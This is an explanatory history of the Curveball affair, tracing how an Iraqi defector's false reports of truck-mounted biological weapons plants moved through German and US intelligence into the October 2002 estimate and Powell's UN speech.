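# Curveball: how one defector's false account of Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories became a confident US claim

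## What intelligence agencies knew about Iraq's biological weapons, and how source reports reach leaders

Curveball was the US code name for Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and falsely told its foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in plants built on trucks. The BND shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human-intelligence arm sent almost 100 reports of it to other US agencies without checking who he was or how he could know. In October 2002, the agencies jointly told the US government that Iraq had mobile biological plants, relying almost entirely on those reports. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, unaware that officers inside the CIA doubted the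 source. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq the next month, and its search teams found no such plants. The CIA withdrew the reports in May 2004. In its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, concluded that the agencies had misjudged Iraq's biological weapons chiefly because they relied so heavily on this one man.

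### A real programme and four years of denial

Iraq had made biological weapons and had lied about them for years, which largely explains why people believed Curveball. A first attempt in the 1970s achieved little. Work resumed in 1985, and in the spring of 1989 a purpose-built plant called Al Hakam began producing botulinum toxin, which paralyses its victims, and then anthrax. Iraqi officials eventually gave this account to UN inspectors, who published it, still unverified, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

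After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq greatly sped up its biological weapons programme. It converted a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant to make more toxin, began filling bombs and missile warheads on a large scale in December, and moved them to four sites in early January 1991, days before the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein authorised their use against Israel, Saudi Arabia and US forces, according to *Biological Warfare* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Iraq did not use them. It later declared that it had made 30,165 litres of agent and armed 157 bombs and 25 warheads. Before the Gulf War, US agencies had thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres.

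In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction, and set up a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that it complied. Iraqi leaders decided not to declare the biological programme and had their staff erase the evidence. The staff also secretly destroyed the weapons, probably in the late spring or summer of 1991. According to Iraq, the order was given orally, and four years later no official could recall the date. Meanwhile Iraq told the inspectors that ten people had once done a little defensive research, and falsely presented Al Hakam as a plant for making biopesticides and single-cell protein.

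The inspectors overcame this largely by tracing Iraq's purchases. In 1988 Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium, the nutrient in which microbes multiply, than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, the cover-up lasted until UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its evidence in early 1995. On 1 July Iraqi officials admitted to an offensive programme but denied ever putting the agents into weapons, and on 4 August they submitted a formal declaration that repeated the denial.

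Three days later Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and for long periods the head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan, where he received asylum. On 17 August Iraqi ministers told UNSCOM's chairman to disregard the declaration of 4 August. They now admitted to filled bombs and warheads, more agents and more sites, and said Kamil had hidden all of this from them. They gave the number of bombs as 166, a figure Iraq later lowered. On 20 August inspectors took possession of a large cache of documents. According to the dates in the United Nations record, Iraq had first admitted to the programme five weeks before Kamil left, but his departure forced it to disclose the rest, including the filled weapons, which mattered most to anyone worried about an attack.

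UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had by then abandoned its biological weapons programme, because discovery would have ruined its chance of relief from UN sanctions. Nobody outside Iraq could be sure of that at the time. According to UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that succeeded UNSCOM, Iraq filed new "full, final and complete" disclosures in 1995, 1996 and 1997. UNSCOM could not confirm them. In January 1999 the inspectors told the United Nations that they could not even draw up a material balance for biological weapons, a tally of what Iraq had made against what it could show it had destroyed.

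One reason was that some Iraqis were still lying about weapons they no longer had. The Iraq Survey Group's annex *Bulk BW Agents* concluded that Iraq had probably never declared thousands of litres of anthrax. It also concluded that programme staff had poured deactivated anthrax on the ground within sight of a presidential palace, and had kept quiet about the site because they were afraid to tell the regime. The inspectors were right that Iraq's accounts were incomplete. They might reasonably have suspected a hidden stockpile, but the explanation was an embarrassing disposal site.

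### What the inspectors' departure took away

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed suspected weapons sites shortly afterwards. Their departure cut off the information they had been collecting. In 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including vaccine plants, universities, breweries and dairies. It had 22 cameras running at three of them, and its biological team made more than 150 visits in the six months from April. A U-2 aircraft photographed the country from high altitude. The United States had no embassy in Baghdad, and after 1998 its agencies had no human sources of their own working on Iraq's weapons.

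Overhead images revealed little about Iraq's biological weapons work, because most biological equipment is dual-use. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Castor beans yield oil for brake fluid, and the leftover mash contains ricin, a poison. An analyst looking at a busy vaccine plant from the air cannot tell whether it is making vaccines or weapons. US analysts wrote in a July 1999 memorandum, quoted in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), that without inspectors and U-2 flights it was hard to judge whether activity at known sites was related to weapons. They had no reliable intelligence that Iraq had resumed production.

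Even so, the agencies expected Iraq to restart its biological weapons programme. In 1997 they had predicted that Iraq would hold off making new agent until sanctions ended or the inspectors' presence shrank. The inspectors had since left, so the second condition was met. In August 1999, before any of Curveball's claims had reached Washington, the agencies judged that the programme was "being revitalized".

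### Why analysts expected a hidden plant, and why it might move

US analysts had learned from the 1995 discovery that they could be wrong by a factor of thirty, and that Iraq could hide a weapons programme from inspectors searching for it inside the country. These were reasonable lessons, and the WMD Commission did not fault the agencies for assuming that Iraq had kept some weapons and was trying to make more. It criticised them for letting that assumption harden over the years until analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons and read contrary evidence as a sign of deception.

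In a memorandum on the mobile plants for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". This inference makes sense only to someone who has already decided that the plants exist. If Iraq hides things well, inspectors will probably find nothing whether or not there is anything to find, so their failure should change an analyst's opinion very little, and it certainly shouldn't make the analyst more confident that the plants exist.

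The idea that Iraq had put biological weapons production on trucks was quite plausible. By 1998 inspectors had overseen the dismantling of Iraq's known fixed production plants, and a mobile plant would be an obvious way to evade inspectors who arrived without notice. Biological production also needs less room than nuclear or chemical work. The larger fermenters that Iraq moved into Al Hakam in 1988 held 1,480 or 1,850 litres each, which is less than two cubic metres. There was also a little documentary evidence. Two undated handwritten notes on the letterhead of Iraq's military-industrial organisation came to light in late 1995, and US analysts took them to show that Iraq had been considering mobile fermentation, which would not establish that it had built any mobile plants.

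Analysts also thought weapons programmes around the world were moving from big fixed factories to small facilities with a civilian use, and a mobile plant fitted that theory. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this made reports of mobile plants very appealing, and said "It's kind of like a built-in bias." The same analyst said that without Curveball's reports, an honest analyst could probably say only that Iraq had a motive to build mobile plants and was trying to buy parts that would suit them.

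### From the debriefing room to the President's desk

Everything else depended on one man's word and on how the agencies handled it. A report from a human source normally passes through several people before it reaches a national leader. It begins with a debriefing, in which an intelligence officer questions the source, usually over many sessions. Here the questioning was done by the BND, a liaison service, meaning a foreign service that shares what it learns. The BND would not give the Americans direct access to Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to them. He spoke in Arabic and English, interpreters translated his words into German, and US officers translated the German into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this caused some misunderstandings.

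The next product is the raw report, which records what the source said and briefly describes him, but does not assess whether he is right. The DIA's human-intelligence arm, Defense HUMINT, wrote these reports from the BND's material and distributed them. Software searches the agencies' databases and gives each analyst a daily file of material on their subject. A source who talks often therefore appears often in these files, and unless the reports make clear that they all come from the same person, an analyst can mistake his repeated claims for confirmation from other sources.

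Analysts and the officers who run human sources should both vet a source before anyone relies on his reports. Analysts can judge whether his story is consistent, whether the technology would work, and whether someone in the job he claims could have known what he reports, but they cannot confirm from their desks that he held that job. The officers are responsible for checking that, and should also find out why he is talking and whether a hostile intelligence service controls him. At the CIA, the Directorate of Operations does this work, and it routinely tries to assess even sources it cannot meet.

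Curveball's reports came through Defense HUMINT, not the Directorate of Operations. Defense HUMINT officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit". They considered validation the analysts' job and thought a source was good if the analysts believed his information. The most important analysts worked at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence and arms control. In early 2000 they compared Curveball's account with older reporting and overhead imagery and found it plausible. Defense HUMINT treated that finding as complete vetting, though it was only half of what was needed. A plausibility check is weak protection against a lying engineer, who can describe a workable plant about as well as an honest one can.

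Analysts then turn raw reports into finished intelligence, which states a judgment. The CIA trains them to put the conclusion first and to attach suitable caveats, but a short paper often has little room for both. Managers review each paper before it is released. The Senate Intelligence Committee learned that the manager who approves a paper often has not read the raw reports behind it, and that managers tend to edit only the prose, not the substance, when the author is an established analyst. A manager who has not read the raw reports cannot tell if the paper has left out a doubt they contained.

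The most authoritative finished product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which presents the judgments of all the agencies. A senior officer oversees a draft, specialists from each agency comment on it and then debate it in a meeting, and an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote. Outside experts usually read the text before the agency heads approve it. This process is reasonably good at bringing out disagreements about evidence everyone has seen, but it works less well when only one agency knows certain facts about a source. The Directorate of Operations gave WINPAC's analysts its messages about the BND's troubles with Curveball, but analysts outside the CIA did not get them and so could hardly raise them in the meeting.

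The last step was the President's Daily Brief, which in those years consisted of short articles with headlines. The WMD Commission read a number of these briefs and thought the format itself did harm. The articles left little room for doubt and the headlines left none. A series of articles on one subject also gave the impression of mounting evidence, even when they all relied on a single source.

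Everyone who received Curveball's information, up to the most senior policymakers, should also have been told that nearly all the intelligence about the mobile plants came from him, that US agencies had no direct access to him, that nobody had established whether he was who he said he was, and that the service in charge of him found him hard to handle. The October 2002 estimate instead said that the agencies considered him "credible". The word apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a reader outside the profession would naturally take it as a judgment of the man himself. Policymakers who knew all this might still have believed him, as the WMD Commission acknowledged, but they would have known the risk they were taking.

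## The defector and his German debriefings

Curveball flew into Munich in November 1999 on a tourist visa and applied for political asylum, speaking Arabic and halting English. He told German immigration officials that he had embezzled money from the Iraqi government and faced prison or worse at home. This was a weak case for asylum, since punishment for theft is not obviously political persecution. The officials sent him to Zirndorf, a refugee centre near Nuremberg, to wait with many other Iraqis. There he changed his story and said he had led a team that fitted out trucks to brew biological weapons. This account comes from *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, a November 2005 Los Angeles Times article by Bob Drogin and John Goetz, based on interviews with about 30 current and former intelligence officials.

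### What he stood to gain

Germany gave Iraqi refugees the most generous benefits in Europe, and several hundred arrived each month. Der Spiegel, quoted in The American Prospect, described a rumour among Iraqis at the Zirndorf camp that one easy way out was through the German secret service's branch office, just outside the gates. Applicants could get to the front of the asylum queue by offering important intelligence, according to The World's *Curveball’s intelligence* (2013). Intelligence officers knew that many people tried this. A former DIA official who helped question about 50 Iraqi émigrés in Germany before the war told the Los Angeles Times, "Most of it was garbage."

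Accounts differ on whether Curveball approached German intelligence or was picked out. In *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (Harper's, 2007), Drogin, who had just published a book on the case, said that after about a month someone noticed from Curveball's paperwork that he was an engineer who had worked for an Iraqi military programme, and pulled him out of the queue. *The CURVEBALL Affair* (Prados, 2007) retells the CBS News version, in which he brought himself to the attention of German intelligence. A service ought to be warier of a volunteer than of someone it has picked out. But if Curveball had heard the camp rumour, he could also have filled in his form to attract the secret service's attention.

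The BND eventually gave Curveball a new identity, a furnished flat, language lessons and enough money that he did not need to work. A BND front company in Munich paid him €3,000 a month until the end of 2008, the year he became a German citizen, according to The Local's *Citizenship for Iraqi informant 'Curveball' sparks questions* (2011). He could not have foreseen all this in 1999, but he seems to have understood that he was trading information for benefits. Officials said he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after Germany granted him asylum. He refused to meet for days and then for weeks, and he asked for money more often. Some CIA officials noticed that his memory had improved markedly while he was seeking residence and got worse once he had it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported.

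Years later, after admitting he had lied, he gave a nobler motive. According to The Local, he told a German newspaper that he had wanted to increase the pressure on Saddam and had thought he was talking to a weapons inspector, not the BND. But in 2001 he went quiet as soon as he had his papers, which a man trying to bring down Saddam had little reason to do.

US and German officials also suspected that Ahmad Chalabi had coached Curveball. Chalabi's exile organisation, the Iraqi National Congress, was campaigning for Saddam's overthrow, and Curveball's brother had worked as a bodyguard for Chalabi. But the BND officer who supervised the case said that the brothers had little contact, and the WMD Commission found no evidence that Chalabi's organisation or anyone else was directing Curveball. CIA officials concluded that he had simply wanted a German visa, and that explanation still fits the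 timing best.

### What he said he had seen, and what he had only heard

Parts of his story were true. He was a chemical engineer from Baghdad who had studied at Baghdad University and joined the city's Chemical Engineering and Design Center in 1994. He had also worked on a seed-processing plant nearby. But according to the personnel file that US investigators found after the war, he was only a trainee, and the center fired him in 1995.

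Curveball gave the BND an inflated account of his career. He said that he had graduated first in his class and that Iraq's Military Industrial Commission, headed by Hussein Kamil, had recruited him. He said that in May 1995 he began helping Rihab Taha, a British-trained microbiologist known as "Dr. Germ", who was planning vehicles that could make biological weapons without the inspectors finding them. Taha was a real person, and she and Kamil had headed Iraq's biological weapons programme before 1991. The engineering centre had served as cover for that programme. He said the new cover was a project to raise crop yields.

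By his own account, he had direct knowledge of only one truck at one site. He said that in July 1997 he had helped assemble a truck-mounted plant at Djerf al-Naddaf, a run-down group of warehouses ten miles south-east of Baghdad. He said he had designed laboratory equipment for the trucks, and he supplied dimensions and temperature ranges, sketched how the system worked and named more than a dozen colleagues. He helped the Germans build a scale model of the site, with a two-storey building that hid the trucks and let them in and out at either end.

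Curveball said that Taha's team planned mobile plants at six sites, from Numaniyah in the south to Tikrit in the north, but that he had visited only Djerf al-Naddaf and had heard about the others from other people. Accounts differ on how many working plants he described. The Los Angeles Times reported three sites already in operation, while Drogin told Harper's that Curveball had described six units moving around Iraq.

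Curveball said he had not seen the truck at Djerf al-Naddaf in use and could not name the microbes it was meant to grow. The BND supervisor told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had worked in the "equipment testing phase" and had nothing to do with producing an agent. David Kay, who read the file when he led the US weapons search in 2003, agreed with the Germans that Curveball had never seen anyone produce an agent. Kay had no reason to protect the BND, so his agreement makes its account considerably more credible.

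The American and German versions conflict on two points, however. According to the *Case Study*, Defense HUMINT's reports stated that one of the mobile units had begun producing biological agents as early as 1997, the year in which Curveball claimed to have helped assemble the truck. If he never saw it run, he must have inferred the production or heard about it, unless someone who handled his account later changed "assembled in 1997" to "producing since 1997". The German accounts do little to settle this, because one senior official said that Curveball could not say whether the equipment worked, while the BND supervisor said that it had worked in the tests.

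The other conflict concerns an accident at Djerf al-Naddaf in 1998 that had supposedly killed 12 technicians. The CIA understood that Curveball had been there. The *Case Study* refers to his "claim that he had been present", and Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's chief of staff, recalled senior CIA officials saying the source had himself been injured. But the BND supervisor said Curveball had only "heard rumors of an accident" and "gave a third-hand account".

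In May 2000 the BND let a doctor working for the CIA draw Curveball's blood to look for antibodies that might show he had been exposed. This is hard to reconcile with the German version, because the test would have been pointless if he had only heard about the accident. He may have claimed at first to have been there and later withdrawn the claim, since Drogin describes him as constantly changing his story. Otherwise, the BND probably knew in 2000 that the Americans had misunderstood and did not correct them.

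### From the interview to the American reader

The BND assigned two case officers to Curveball, along with a team of chemists, biologists and other experts. They began questioning him around the turn of the year and did not finish until September 2001. A debriefing normally takes a few weeks, or perhaps a few months for someone senior. During the questioning, he began to learn German and mixed it with his Arabic and English, which the senior BND officer said explained some of the confusion.

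At first Curveball was charming and eager to please, and he gave complex engineering details. As the questions got harder, he became moody, mixed up places and dates, and worried about his wife and parents in Baghdad. According to Drogin, he also tried to run away.

The gaps in Curveball's knowledge made him seem more credible. A BND analyst said that if he had claimed expertise in biological weapons or access to other secret programmes, "It would be easier to assume he was lying." The CIA's analysts found him credible because he offered so much technical detail. Between them, the two services took both his knowledge and his ignorance as signs of honesty, and it is hard to see what answer would have made them suspicious.

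The BND had interviewed Hussein Kamil after he fled to Jordan, and Kamil had said there was "nothing, absolutely nothing left at all", according to the Der Spiegel passage in The American Prospect. Kamil was talking about existing weapons, so he did not strictly contradict a plan to build new plants. But he had headed the organisation Curveball said he was recruited by, and Kamil left Iraq three months after the planning had supposedly begun. The BND had good reason to ask why Kamil had not mentioned the plan.

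From the interview room, the information went through several more hands:

1. The BND wrote summaries of the interviews in German. It sent them to Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, and to Munich House, a nineteenth-century mansion that the DIA used as a clandestine base. The DIA had the case because Curveball had happened to land in Munich, where its team was responsible for liaison with the Germans.
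2. The DIA team translated the German summaries into English and then wrote its own summaries of them.
3. Defense HUMINT's headquarters in Clarendon, Virginia, received these and passed reports to WINPAC. The Los Angeles Times counted 95 of them, or about one a week.
4. WINPAC's experts consulted other specialists, including an independent laboratory, and CIA artists made detailed drawings from Curveball's crude sketches.

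An American analyst was reading an English summary of a German summary of a conversation that had often passed through an interpreter. The CIA could not check the original words because, as Prados recounts, the BND refused to hand over the interview transcripts. The main risk was losing the distinction between what Curveball had seen and what he had only heard. A summary could accurately report his statement that 12 men died in an accident but leave out that he was repeating a rumour. The artists made this worse, since a careful drawing of a truck looks equally convincing whatever it is based on. A former CIA operations official feared that, with so much translating and commenting, the material "could have gotten sexed up by accident".

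Robin Butler, who led Britain's inquiry into the prewar intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had spoken only of trucks producing a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads. Butler said the BND's reports to London were incomplete and misled the British into assuming that the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores. The British received the German summaries directly, so it was the BND, not the DIA's translators or the CIA's analysts, that left out this important limit on Curveball's claim.

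### Why the BND kept the Americans away

The BND said Curveball refused to meet Americans because he hated them. DIA files therefore listed him as a "blue" source, meaning that the Germans would not let US officers see him; US officers could interview "red" sources. The BND also said several times that he spoke no English. This was untrue, and the BND's officers must have known it, because he sometimes spoke English when they interviewed him.

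The claim that he hated Americans is harder to judge. His mother was shocked when US investigators asked her about it in Baghdad after the war. She said he loved Americans, and showed the investigators his old bedroom, which was full of posters of American rock stars. He may still have told the BND something different in 1999.

The Germans had other reasons they did not give. Curveball said that the trucks contained German-made equipment, and Drogin told Harper's that this made German officials very nervous. The two services had also been on poor terms since the Cold War, when the BND complained that it was treated as a second-class agency. But the BND may simply have been doing what intelligence services usually do with a valuable source. "We would never let them see one of ours," a former CIA operations officer said. In autumn 2002 the BND allowed CIA analysts to send questions for Curveball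 but still would not let them question him themselves.

An American did meet Curveball before the war, although retellings of the case often say that none did. The doctor who took his blood in May 2000 was a US Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA's Directorate of Operations, according to the *Case Study*. The BND introduced the doctor as a German, and he stayed silent throughout because he did not speak German fluently. The blood tests were inconclusive, but the doctor came away with several worries about Curveball, one of them prompted by Curveball's excellent English. No American was able to question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

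### The "conduit", and who should have checked

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* called Defense HUMINT's failure even to try to validate Curveball's reporting a major failure of tradecraft. Defense HUMINT officials called themselves only a "conduit", which was partly excusable because they could not talk to him, but the Commission did not accept that excuse.

Defense HUMINT had leads it could have used to check Curveball's background. He had named his employer, his university and more than a dozen colleagues, and other Iraqi émigrés were passing through the same German system. Even if these inquiries had failed, Defense HUMINT could have told its readers that it had tried and been unable to confirm his background.

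Defense HUMINT officials did not act as if they were neutral about Curveball, either. On 11 February 2003, six days after Powell's speech, part of the CIA's Directorate of Operations wrote to Defense HUMINT, concerned that nobody had vetted him. The Defense HUMINT division chief who received the message told a subordinate that he was "shocked" at the suggestion that the source might be unreliable. The subordinate complained in a reply, which went to the CIA by mistake, that "CIA is up to their old tricks". If Defense HUMINT had only been passing on someone else's reports, it had no basis for shock, because it had done nothing to find out whether Curveball was reliable.

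BND officials blamed the Americans. In 2005 five senior officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had warned US intelligence that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. They described his information as often vague and mostly second-hand, and one said, "We made clear we could not verify the things he said." August Hanning, the BND's president at the time, later said that "the BND was burned," according to The Local. He said that he had set out his concerns in a letter to the CIA's director, George Tenet, and that the Americans had assured him that Powell would not use the material.

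The Germans look much less cautious in the US record. According to the *Case Study*, the BND kept officially backing Curveball's reporting, even when one of its representatives privately expressed serious doubts in 2002. A CIA memorandum from that December described a 2001 meeting, hosted by a foreign service, at which all the participating services had judged the core of his reporting "reliable". On 20 December 2002, the BND agreed that the United States could use his information publicly if it protected the source. That agreement is hard to reconcile with Hanning's complaint, though he may have believed that Powell's speech was a separate matter. Kundnani (2011) adds that the BND never admitted that Curveball was not credible.

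Both sides may be telling the truth about what they said to each other. "We cannot verify this" is a real warning, but it is much weaker than "we think he is lying", and a service can give it while still officially supporting its source. The BND officials who spoke in 2005 did so anonymously, after everyone knew the story was false, and had every reason to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. The reporters could not ask Curveball himself, because BND officials had threatened to take away his money, housing and protection if he met the reporters. The American account has a similar weakness, since the WMD Commission interviewed neither Curveball nor the Germans who had handled him.

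The two services also reassured each other. BND officials said that their American colleagues had repeatedly told them that three or four sources supported Curveball's story. When the BND supervisor watched Powell's speech on television, he assumed that the Americans must have much more evidence from satellites, aircraft and special forces. At the CIA, the December 2002 memorandum listed the favourable judgment of several foreign services among the reasons for believing Curveball, even though his story had originally come from the BND.

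## How the wording hardened between 2000 and October 2002

Defense HUMINT sent out the last of Curveball's reports in September 2001. US agencies made their most confident statements about Iraq's mobile plants a year later. In between, they gained very little new evidence, and some of it came from a man the DIA had already declared a fabricator. Yet the agencies replaced "suggests" with "has" and dropped admissions such as "we cannot confirm".

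The table lists the main papers in order. "BW" in the quotations stands for biological warfare. Only extracts from most of these papers are public, so some of the missing caveats may be on other pages. The two US inquiries give no date for the only report from one other source, which may have arrived in 2002.

| Date | Document | Decisive wording | New evidence since the last one | Caveat lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
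| August 1999 | National Intelligence Estimate on biological weapons worldwide | "we judge it is being revitalized" | Starting point | Starting point |
| December 2000 | Update to that estimate | "new information suggests" a "large-scale, redundant, and concealed" capability | Curveball's reports, which began in January 2000 | The published passages do not mention that one man supplied the information |
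| December 2000 | Assessment for the National Security Council | "credible reporting from a single source suggests"; "We cannot confirm" | The same reports | None |
| October 2001 | WINPAC paper | Iraq "continues to produce at least…three BW agents" | More reports from Curveball; one from another asylum seeker | "Suggests", "single source" and "cannot confirm" |
| January 2002 | DIA assessment | "Some aspects" are active; most elements are "probably larger and more advanced" | None identified | None: the DIA's analysts hedged more than WINPAC's |
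| July 2002 | CIA judgment for senior policymakers | Iraq "has transportable production facilities for BW agents…according to defectors" | One report, from a defector the DIA declared a fabricator in May | "A single source" became a plural |
| September 2002 | CIA director's testimony to Senate committees | "we know Iraq has developed a redundant capability" | None identified | Any mention of defectors; the line between judging and knowing |
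| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons"; "high confidence" | None identified | "We assess", in the headline sentence |
| October 2002 | CIA's public white paper | "All key aspects…are active" | None: its authors took the judgments from the estimate | "We judge", in both main sentences on biological weapons |

### From a forecast to "we know"

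The agencies had begun to claim more than their evidence supported before Curveball's first report. In February 1999, two months after the inspectors left, they judged that Iraq's production of biological weapons was largely dormant, though it could resume within days. By August they had no new plant or source to cite, but they wrote as if production had restarted, as they had long expected.

In December 2000 the agencies issued two papers that drew on Curveball. In the update to the 1999 estimate, they attributed their alarming assessment to "new information". They were much franker about how little evidence they had in the other paper, which the National Security Council had requested. They disclosed there that a single source had described seven plants on trucks and railway wagons and had said that some had already produced agents, and they called this "unconfirmed". They added that they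 could not tell whether Iraq was diverting its vaccine and pesticide factories to weapons work.

The agencies already believed in 2000 that Iraq had biological weapons. By 2002, they mostly just expressed less doubt in their reports. The paper for the National Security Council contained the judgment that "Iraq retains stockpiles of chemical and biological agents and munitions". The Senate Intelligence Committee therefore slightly oversimplified when it later wrote that all assessments before October 2002 had stated only that Iraq *could* have biological weapons.

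WINPAC's paper of October 2001 had little of this caution, at least in the sentences quoted in the *Case Study*. WINPAC's analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents, and possibly two more, and that the mobile plants helped give it greater capabilities than before the Gulf War. If the Germans were right that Curveball could not name the microbes, he is unlikely to have told the analysts which agents Iraq was producing. They may have inferred the names from what Iraq had made before 1991. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, their colleagues who worked on chemical weapons did this in 2002, when they named four chemical agents that Iraq had once produced and could probably still make.

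The DIA was more careful in January 2002, when its analysts wrote that "some aspects" of the biological programme were active and that Iraq was "reportedly using mobile trailers". In the joint estimate that October, "some aspects" became "all key aspects", and "probably" was dropped from the comparison with the programme before the Gulf War. A DIA analyst had played a leading part in drafting one of the papers that went into the estimate, and had emailed it to the other agencies three times. He told Senate staff that the agencies' comments had only added detail and "refined our assessments".

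In July 2002 the CIA told senior policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants "according to defectors". The CIA was citing three men, but Curveball had supplied nearly all the detail.

In September George Tenet, the CIA's director, also stopped mentioning the defectors. He told the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees that "we know" Iraq could make biological agents in mobile units. US analysts are supposed to distinguish between what they know, what they don't know and what they think, a rule often credited to Colin Powell from his time as the country's senior military officer. The CIA knew that a man had told the Germans about such plants, but it had never questioned him itself.

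An official at the National Intelligence Council, which produces national intelligence estimates, then assembled the October estimate's biological section from existing papers, including the text and background notes for Tenet's testimony before the same two committees. This partly reversed the expected order, in which the agencies first reach a joint judgment and the director then testifies from it.

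### What the October estimate claimed

Four senators asked for the estimate between 9 and 17 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war. The agencies received a first draft on 23 September, met for one day on the 25th, and approved and printed the final text on 1 October. Such estimates typically take three to six months. The council skipped the usual panel of outside experts, and its vice chairman told Senate staff that any outsiders would have been "an amen chorus".

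In the second sentence of the key judgments, the estimate's summary, the agencies wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". In the body of the estimate, they instead wrote the weaker "we assess that Iraq has some BW agent". This wording presents the claim as an opinion and refers only to biological agent, the microbe or toxin itself, which still needs a device to spread it. A CIA analyst who worked on biological weapons later told Senate staff that the sentence in the key judgments should have included the words "we assess".

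Adding those words would have been more honest, but it might not have changed much, because the analysts believed the claim at the time. They later regretted how they had labelled it. In a box showing their confidence in selected judgments, the agencies put Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "High Confidence" and listed no biological judgment under moderate or low confidence.

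The summary also omitted a caveat about smallpox. In December 2001 the agencies had judged the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme to be about even, and had rated their information as "poor". The body of the October estimate repeated the even chance and added that "credible evidence is limited". The officials responsible for the summary kept the odds but cut the caveat, partly to save space. The United States was then debating whether to vaccinate its population against smallpox. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau answered "Absolutely" when Senate staff asked whether someone who read only the summary would have been misled.

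The agencies wrote that Baghdad "has transportable facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents". They calculated that seven of these truck-mounted plants, if all were working, would need 14 to 26 weeks to make as much agent as UN inspectors thought Iraq had produced before the Gulf War.

Curveball's reports also supported judgments that seemed unrelated to trucks. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed eight judgments behind the claim that Iraq's programme had grown, and his reports were part of the evidence for five of them. One was that Iraq had mastered the production of dried agent, which spreads over a much wider area than liquid. Of the 14 reports the agencies gave the committee to support this, 13 described drying and milling equipment with no clear link to weapons. The other, Curveball's, described spray dryers on the trucks. This is hard to reconcile with Robin Butler's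 statement that Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry.

Curveball's reporting also influenced the section on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons programme left. They moved back from that view because of Curveball's reporting, reasoning that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. The Commission used the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the underlying evidence. A policymaker who read confident findings on both biological and chemical weapons could easily have taken them as independent signs of Iraq's intentions.

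### How "credible" came to describe the man

The WMD Commission charitably read "credible" to mean only that the reporting was technically plausible. That reading fits the agencies' first uses of the word better than their later ones.

In December 2000 the agencies described the reports as "credible reporting from a single source" and, in another passage, as "credible US military reporting". An engineer can check whether fermenters of a given size would fit and work on a truck, so it is fair to call a report credible in that limited sense. The second phrase was still unfortunate, because the information came from Germany.

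By October 2002 the agencies were applying the word "credible" to Curveball himself. The estimate called him "a credible source" and "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". This is a different claim from saying that a design would work. Calling a witness credible normally means that one can believe what he says he saw, and no US agency had established that about Curveball.

The CIA's memorandum on the mobile plants for a senior policymaker suggests that some analysts did mean "credible" as a judgment of the man. In it they described one source as "credible" and another as "of undetermined reliability", a contrast that makes sense only if "credible" meant reliable. The analysts probably did not set out to deceive anybody. They had found the story plausible early in 2000 and worked with it ever since, and they seem to have stopped noticing the difference between a plausible story and a trustworthy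 source.

Stating the difference would have taken about two lines in a document of some 90 pages.

### "Multiple sensitive sources"

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their judgment about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Four people had reported mobile facilities of some kind, so "multiple" was literally correct, but Curveball had supplied about 100 detailed reports and the other three had supplied one each. A reader would probably take the phrase to mean several informants of roughly equal weight, any one of whom could be wrong without much harm to the conclusion. Without Curveball, the agencies would have had three reports, including one from the known fabricator.

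The need to protect the informant is a weak defence of the vaguer wording in 2002. Intelligence agencies often have good reason to be vague, because a more exact description can help a hostile service find an informant. But the paper for the National Security Council was also classified, and in it the agencies wrote "a single source" without revealing who he was. They could have used the same words in 2002, or added that one source had provided nearly all the reporting.

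The effect also extended to the CIA's own Directorate of Operations, which, according to the *Case Study*, did not realise how heavily the analysts were relying on Curveball. Its officers knew of the BND's troubles with him, but had much less reason to press those concerns if they thought he was one source among several.

### Repetition in the daily brief

Senior officials had been receiving Curveball's information since the spring of 2000, more than two years before the agencies wrote the October 2002 estimate. Some of the reporting on Iraq's weapons reached them through the President's Daily Brief. The WMD Commission explained that readers' questions about a subject could lead to more articles on it in the Brief.

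When an official reads a short article about Iraq and asks the briefer a question, the CIA often answers with another short article, which may go to other readers too. An official with a strong interest in one subject can therefore prompt a series of articles on it. Colleagues who receive them see the subject keep coming up, but don't see the questions behind the articles.

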